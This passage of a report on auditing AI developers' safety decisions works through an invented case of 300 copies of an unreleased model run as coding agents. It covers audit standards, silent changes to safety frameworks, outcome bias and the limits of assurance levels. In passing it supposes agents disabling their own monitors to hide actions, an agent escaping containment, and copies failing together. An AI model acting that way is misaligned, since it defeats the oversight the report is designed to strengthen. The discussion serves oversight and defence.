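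An executive can sign a complete record without understanding it, especially if the decision is urgent or an AI system wrote much of the text. As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues develop the *Personal Understanding Statement*, which Bloomfield, one of the team, had defined in earlier work. In the statement, the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough to make this particular decision and gives evidence for the claim.

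The statement covers four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and what follows if it is wrong, and the reason for asking this question instead of another. For each, the person should be able to do five things. Applied to the 300 copies, these might be:

- *Reason*: trace how a criterion of 0.01 leads to a requirement that safeguards fail less than once in 200 times.
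- *Explain*: describe the argument in plain words to a sceptical colleague.
- *Predict*: say what would happen to the argument if all the copies failed together.
- *Challenge*: find the assumption that carries the most weight and suggest how it might be false.
- *Revise*: say how the plan should change if two of the 600 attempts succeeded.

Nobody can master every detail, so the decision-maker may rely on an expert but must state why that trust is justified. The statement also lists what the person does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. For example, an executive might not know how the monitor works internally but need only its test results. If the executive doesn't understand why the tests count as independent, however, the decision does depend on that, and they must learn why, justify relying on somebody else, or decline to decide. The final verdict is that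 the person's understanding is sufficient, sufficient subject to reservations, or insufficient.

Four people with backgrounds including safety engineering, decision strategy and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. They played the roles of expert and decision-maker at a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They also sketched how the method would apply to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much greater.

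The exercise changed the robotics decision. The team could not make a convincing case for using the agent as the company had first proposed, so it narrowed the agent's role and added controls. It also replaced the decision to deploy with one about whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Team members who had helped build the safety argument found gaps in their own understanding when they wrote the statements.

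The trial is evidence that people can produce the documents and that doing so can improve a plan. The team devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them, so the trial could not show whether they distinguish someone who understands a case from someone who has memorised it. The trial also had no comparison group, no real executive and no commercial deadline. A company could still adopt the easiest parts now, such as the register and a requirement to defend the case without AI help.

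### Consistency and disclosed changes

A good record of one decision is less useful if the company changes its rules before the next one. As under IAS 8, the company should treat similar projects alike and change its method only if a new rule requires it or the new method is better. It should not relax a criterion while a project that would benefit from the change is awaiting approval.

Outsiders also need to know that a change has happened. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often they can learn this from what companies publish. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each change that affected what a company had promised, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

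Companies had published such an account for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 of these changes. In those accounts, they did not mention 30% of the changes even in general terms. For another 34%, they mentioned the type of commitment but not what had happened to it. Zhu therefore calls 64% of the changes silent under a strict standard and 30% under a lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

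Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes other than entirely new commitments weakened, removed or relocated a promise. Under the strict standard, 70% of the changes that weakened a promise were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research originally referred to a doubling of the pace of progress in 2020–2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

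Companies also added 173 commitments, so the 75% does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. A language model first coded the changes, other runs and models checked the coding, and Zhu settled disagreements, but no other person coded the changes independently. The models largely agreed with Zhu about whether an account mentioned a change, but agreed less about whether it was specific enough. Zhu makes no claim about motive, since the people who write these announcements may simply be more eager to describe what they have added.

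The existing rules do not solve the problem, because a company can satisfy them with a general description. California requires a justification for a material change, and the EU code requires a log of how and why the framework changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and its direction. Anthropic has published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 changes were silent under the strict standard. A list is useful even with a redline, which shows every edit but not which ones matter.

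The invented company should also calculate how each change to its own criteria would have affected earlier decisions. Suppose it raises its limit from 0.01 expected serious incidents to 0.05. This changes only one digit in the framework, but for the 300 copies, the safeguards would be allowed to fail once in 40 times instead of once in 200, and 120 successful tests would be enough instead of 600.

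## How would an auditor test such a judgement?

An audit compares something with a benchmark. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write. An auditor who examines the decision to use 300 copies of an unreleased model has no outside benchmark for the most important question, because the company itself chose the limit of 0.01 expected serious incidents. If it had chosen a limit of 10, it could easily have met it, and an audit that only confirmed this would have falsely reassured people.

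### When a company's own criteria are good enough

The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000) is an international standard for auditors' work beyond financial accounts. It allows criteria designed for a single case, but only if they have five characteristics.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A question about the 300 copies |
|---|---|---|
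| Relevance | The results help readers make decisions | Does a count of serious incidents tell the board enough about possible harm? |
| Completeness | The results omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Which dangerous acts does the definition of "serious" leave out? |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | Would two auditors agree on which changes were "unauthorised"? |
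| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | Who chose 0.01, and did they gain from approval? |
| Understandability | Readers can understand the results | Do they know that 0.01 means roughly a 1 in 100 chance of an incident? |

An auditor asking the completeness question would find a gap in the company's definition of a serious incident. The company forbids agents to alter their own monitoring, but the definition does not cover breaches of that rule, even though an agent that disabled its monitor could hide everything else it did.

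Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as criteria. If a company's only test is that it feels "confident" in its safeguards, and it refuses to replace that test, the auditor must decline the job unless a law requires the work. Even then, the auditor cannot claim to have followed ISAE 3000. This could matter in Illinois, where developers will need yearly audits from 2028 but may still write vague policies.

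Auditors normally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, but they don't presume this of a company's own criteria. When criteria are specially designed, the IAASB considers it desirable for the people who will rely on the audit, or those who commission it, to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. An audit is more likely to serve a rational purpose if its readers helped to choose the criteria. For the 300 copies, the company could ask its board, and preferably a regulator too, to agree to the limit before anyone runs a test.

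None of the five characteristics determines how strict a limit should be. A limit of 10 expected incidents could be relevant, clear and easy to apply consistently. The auditor should therefore state the limit beside the conclusion and comment separately on the company's reasons for choosing it. An auditor can establish that the figure was not derived from anything, but has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

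An auditor could also use criteria from the hierarchy of sources, such as whether the company searched for existing rules and answered objections. These criteria depend less on how much risk the company is willing to accept. No recognised body has issued the hierarchy either, so the auditor would have to justify using it.

### How auditors examine an estimate

Financial auditors often check figures that nobody can observe directly, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans. They follow a standard that Ireland's audit regulator publishes, with some Irish additions, as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 540* (2023). It gives them three approaches, which they can combine:

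- look at what has happened since the company made the estimate, up to the date of the auditor's report;
- test how managers made the estimate;
- make an independent estimate, either as a single figure or as a range.

Waiting for events helps an auditor assess a bank's bad loans but is little help with a rare disaster. The other two approaches suit safety decisions better.

To test how managers made an estimate, the auditor examines the method, the assumptions and the data. The method must be appropriate and the arithmetic correct, and there must be a good reason for any change since the last estimate. The data must be relevant and reliable, and managers must have understood them properly. Significant assumptions must be consistent with one another and with those the company makes elsewhere. For example, a developer that tells investors its new model is far more independent than the old one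 can't assume in its safety case that the two behave alike.

An auditor who produces a range may include only reasonable amounts that the evidence supports. This prevents the auditor from making the range so wide that any figure passes. The auditor must also avoid favouring evidence that supports the company over evidence that contradicts it.

Under IAASA's standard, the auditor also checks the managers' judgements for bias, even if each is reasonable on its own. Suppose a safety case contains 12 judgements that could each have gone either way, and all 12 went in favour of approval. If they were coin tosses, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. Real judgements are not random and often depend on one another, so the pattern does not prove bias, but the auditor should ask for an explanation.

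### Could a stranger follow the record?

Auditors must also document their own work. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023) requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand what the auditors did, what they found, and which significant judgements led to their conclusions. A spoken explanation can clarify the file but can't replace it. If the auditors found information that conflicts with their conclusion on a significant matter, they must document how they dealt with it. Anyone who changes the file after it is complete must record the reason, the date, and who made and reviewed the change.

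These rules apply to auditors rather than to the companies they examine, but most would suit a developer's decision record. The stranger would then be an experienced safety engineer from another organisation, who should be able to learn from the record why the limit is 0.01 without having to ask the project's manager.

The standard lets auditors keep their files short by leaving out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. A developer should depart from the standard here and keep its dated drafts, because they are some of the best evidence of whether the reasons came before the conclusion.

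### The railway assessor

The European Commission's railway regulation gives the independent assessor a limited role. The company proposing a significant change normally appoints the assessor itself, at the earliest appropriate stage. The assessor may work for the same company if it meets the requirements for independence and competence and is officially accredited or recognised. It studies the change thoroughly, then checks the company's safety processes and how the company applied them.

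The assessor can't choose how the company shows that a risk is acceptable. If a manufacturer justifies a new door by comparing it with an existing one, the assessor can't insist on a numerical risk estimate instead, but it can find that the comparison fails the regulation's conditions. The assessor's report covers its plan, its scope and limitations, any breaches it found, its recommendations and its conclusions. The company then decides how to respond. It may reject a finding, but it must justify and document the disagreement. It must also declare in writing that it has controlled every identified hazard to an acceptable level.

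This arrangement keeps responsibility with the company and means the assessor doesn't have to judge a method it chose itself. Appointing the assessor early also lets it see the assumptions and criteria before the results. However, the company can choose an assessor likely to agree with it, and can overrule one that doesn't. Railways also have a national safety authority, but it may request more checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. AI developers in most places have no equivalent authority, so a developer that uses this arrangement should send every written disagreement with the assessor to its board, and to a regulator where one has the power to act.

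### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost and readiness estimates below date from January 2026, and the cost figures are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could miss | Ready | Cost |
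|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from outside, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and actual practice | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Decision records, unredacted safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | Long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, processes and staff, and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
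| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

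An audit of the 300-copy decision would need to be at level 2. At level 1, the auditor studies one system and takes most of the company's statements at face value, so it could test the model but not find out how managers made the decision. At level 2, the auditor can read the decision records, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests.

Practice fell well short of this at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, although a small but growing number of projects with government institutes had tested deeper access, including to internal documents. Most assessments examined a model at one point in time rather than the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first level 1 audits.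 They also note that companies' claims about their safeguards were often too vague to verify, which is another example of the lack of suitable criteria.

The plan gives auditors more freedom than a railway assessor. They would choose their own tests and could also define success and failure. Letting them choose the tests is easy to defend, because a company that picks its own tests can avoid its weak points. It is harder to justify letting them define success, which would stop a company from setting itself an easy target but would leave a private audit firm to decide how much danger the public should accept. It would be better to set that limit by law or in a public standard.

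An accurate audit can also mislead if readers apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might correctly approve the containment of the 300 copies while another team runs a more dangerous model with weaker controls. Even for the same model, adding a new tool may make the conclusion false. The audit report should therefore name the system, tools and access it covers, and should lapse when any of these changes materially.

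Philanthropists and developers currently fund most of this work. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year, even if the fee does not depend on the result. In other fields, rules on auditors' independence often treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety policies.

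Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The money could also come from a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Brundage and colleagues would require somebody other than the developer to pay at level 3, but they don't recommend any of these options yet because there is little evidence about how well each works.

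### An audit of the 300 copies

Suppose the company has approved the first stage, with 20 copies for 10 days, and asks an auditor to examine that decision and the case for the later stages. The details of this audit are invented.

**Did the company miss a standard?** The auditor lists the rules that might apply before reading the company's list, so that the company's view does not limit the search. According to the decision record, the state laws and the EU code set no level of risk. This is nearly right, but the code comes close to setting one for protecting parameters against outside attackers. The auditor asks whether an attacker could use the agents to reach the parameters. The company has blocked the agents' access to them, so the omission probably did not affect the decision, but the record needs correcting.

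**Did the company ignore a closer analogy?** The company based its access rules on those meant to prevent employees from misusing their positions. Employees usually misbehave separately, whereas 300 copies of a model share the same parameters and may all go wrong for the same reason. A faulty software update that reaches every computer at once is a closer analogy. Careful companies send an update to a few computers first and keep a way to undo it. The staged plan already does much of this, so here too the company reached a sensible result, even though its search for analogies was incomplete.

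The auditor also checks whether the borrowed rules still work in their new setting. For example, requiring two people to approve a sensitive action gives little protection if one approver is replaced by another copy of the model.

An auditor would check whether the assumptions hold. The old model's record is consistent with up to 0.000075 serious incidents per agent-day, or about 1.5 incidents over the 20,200 agent-days in the staged plan. New safeguards that fail at most once in 200 times would reduce this to about 0.0076, under the limit of 0.01. But the result would exceed the limit if the new model's incident rate were a third higher than the rate assumed for the old one, and the company already knows that the new model is more persistent.

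A useful test from the railway regulation is that minor changes in the assumptions behind such calculations must not lead to significantly different requirements. The case for the whole project fails this test, but the case for the first stage is much less sensitive to its assumptions because that stage has only 200 agent-days. Even if the new model were 130 times as troublesome as the old one, the first stage alone would stay within the limit.

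The auditor then asks for the log of every attempt to defeat the safeguards, including any the team abandoned or excluded. The company reported 600 attempts and no failures. If it had left out a single failure, perhaps because someone thought the test was unfair, the 95% bound would rise from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 126. The expected number of incidents for the whole project would then be about 0.012, which is over the limit.

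The company also assumes that its monitoring detects every serious incident. To test this, the auditor plants 60 harmless imitations of such incidents without warning the monitoring team. Even if the monitoring detects all 60, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 1 in 20. The company should replace "every" with a figure it can support.

Auditors of estimates also check that managers can do what they say they will. In the second stage, a person must approve every change that 100 copies make to research code. If each copy proposes five changes a day and the company has ten reviewers, each reviewer must handle 50 changes a day, with less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The auditor asks to see how long reviewers spent on each change in earlier projects and how often they rejected one.

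**Did the company record dissent and answer it?** The record contains one objection, that all 300 copies could fail together. The company responded by separating them into six groups of 50. This answers only part of the objection, because separation stops a rogue agent in one group from influencing the others but does nothing about a fault that every copy shares. The auditor also interviews several people the record does not mention, without their managers present, and asks whether they had doubts and what happened when they raised them.

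**Did it treat similar cases alike?** The auditor compares this decision with the company's decisions on other internal projects, including some it refused and some it classed as routine. If an earlier project with the same risks had to meet a stricter limit, the company must explain the difference. The combined risk of small projects also needs checking. The European Commission's regulation lets a railway company stop analysing hazards with very small risks only if their combined risk stays below a defined share of the overall risk. A developer could set a similar cap for its routine projects.

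The auditor can then reach one of four findings:

- *Supported.* The criteria were suitable, the company met them, and a competent outsider could have found the decision reasonable given what was knowable at the time.
- *Supported in part.* The evidence justifies a narrower decision than the one the company made or proposes to make.
- *Not supported.* The evidence contradicts the decision, or has a gap so serious that no competent outsider could find the decision reasonable.
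- *No conclusion.* The criteria were too vague or the auditor could not get enough evidence. If the company refused access without a good reason, the report should disclose this, and the auditor may draw an unfavourable inference from it.

The auditor reports any breach of the law or company policy separately, because a reasonable decision can still break a rule. A finding of "supported" does not mean that the company made the only reasonable choice.

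For the 300 copies, approval of the first stage is supported. The case for the whole project is only partly supported until the company has evidence about how the new model behaves. The company should also widen its definition of a serious incident and respond properly to the dissent.

### Judging a decision after an accident

Suppose an agent escapes on the sixth day of the first stage. The escape does not change the evidence the company had when it approved the project, but the auditor will probably find it harder to call the decision reasonable.

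Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate the same decision more favourably if it turned out well than if it turned out badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles with money, along with the results. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the decision-maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. The results influenced their ratings even though the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

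The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 people recruited online, which again found that outcomes affected the ratings. In the original, the same people judged both good and bad outcomes. The replication used different people for each, which is closer to an audit because an auditor sees only what actually happened. These studies give auditors good reason to guard against the effect, but they can't show how large it would be in a real audit, because the participants were students and online volunteers, not trained auditors.

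The usual advice is to consider only what was known when the judgement was made. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) gives this advice to staff who review one another's cases, and suggests asking how a colleague reached a decision and how the same reasoning would work in other situations. Similarly, IAASA's standard on estimates requires auditors to look at how past estimates turned out, because this may reveal a weakness in the company's methods. But the review is not meant to challenge judgements that were appropriate given the information available then.

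An auditor who intends to judge fairly may still be influenced by the outcome, as Baron and Hershey's students were even though they had the same information as the decision-maker. It would be safer to keep the outcome from the auditor. A developer could seal a copy of the record on the day it decides, and an auditor who has not heard about any later accident could assess that copy. This would be impossible after a famous accident, so it is better to appoint an assessor early enough to judge the decision before anyone knows the result. The auditor should also sample decisions at random, because an audit of only the decisions that ended badly would miss careless ones that ended well.

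These remedies seem sensible, but the outcome-bias experiments described here did not test them. An auditor who uses them should still consider the accident, because it may have exposed a weakness that an ordinary test would have found.

### Does the procedure merely dress up a decision already made?

A sceptic could still object that managers decide first and then write whatever the procedure requires. With five steps and several sources at each, a clever team can probably find support for the answer it wants. An AI model can also draft a persuasive record in minutes, so well-written reasons are now even weaker evidence of careful thought.

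The charge is plausible, but an auditor can look for evidence of it. If the managers had already decided, the criterion may have appeared or changed after the test results arrived, so the auditor can compare the dates of drafts, test logs and approvals. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors *pre-register* their own tests by writing down the questions, measures and conditions for success before seeing any results. Developers could pre-register their tests too.

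The auditor should look at budgets, contracts and staff plans as well as the safety file, to find commitments the company made before the review began. If it had already promised the agents' results to a customer or moved its human researchers to other work, the reviewers had little real freedom to refuse.

If a review procedure affects decisions, it should sometimes change what teams propose. Suppose the company has approved its last 40 proposals exactly as their teams first submitted them. If each proposal had even a 10% chance of being changed in review, the chance of all 40 passing unchanged would be about 1.5%. Review may still have influenced the proposals, because teams learn what reviewers expect and drop weak ideas before submitting them. An auditor could check whether that happened by looking at early drafts and abandoned proposals.

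The auditor can also test the procedure directly:

- *Hide the answer.* Remove the conclusion from the file, give the evidence to two independent teams, and see whether they reach the company's decision.
- *Argue the opposite.* Ask a team to use the same hierarchy and evidence to justify starting all 300 copies at once. If its case is as strong as the company's, the hierarchy did little to constrain this decision.
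- *Change a fact.* Tell the executive that five of the 600 attempts succeeded, and ask what the company should do. An executive who would approve the same plan anyway was not relying on the tests.

None of these is conclusive alone, since some questions have two reasonable answers. But if the company repeatedly chooses the more profitable answer, the auditor has evidence of bias that no single record could provide.

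An auditor may also find that a decision was sound but that the company wrote its reasons afterwards. The auditor's report should state both. The evidence may justify the 20 copies, but readers have less reason to trust the company's next decision, because the company did not reach this one by following its procedure.

A company determined to deceive could forge dates, stage a mild dissent and coach its staff. An auditor might not discover this in a level 2 audit, which relies on the assumption that the company is not actively deceiving them. An easy way to make forgery harder is for the company to send the auditor a *cryptographic hash* of its criteria before testing begins. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The company could keep the criteria private until later, when the auditor could use the hash to confirm that they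 had not changed.
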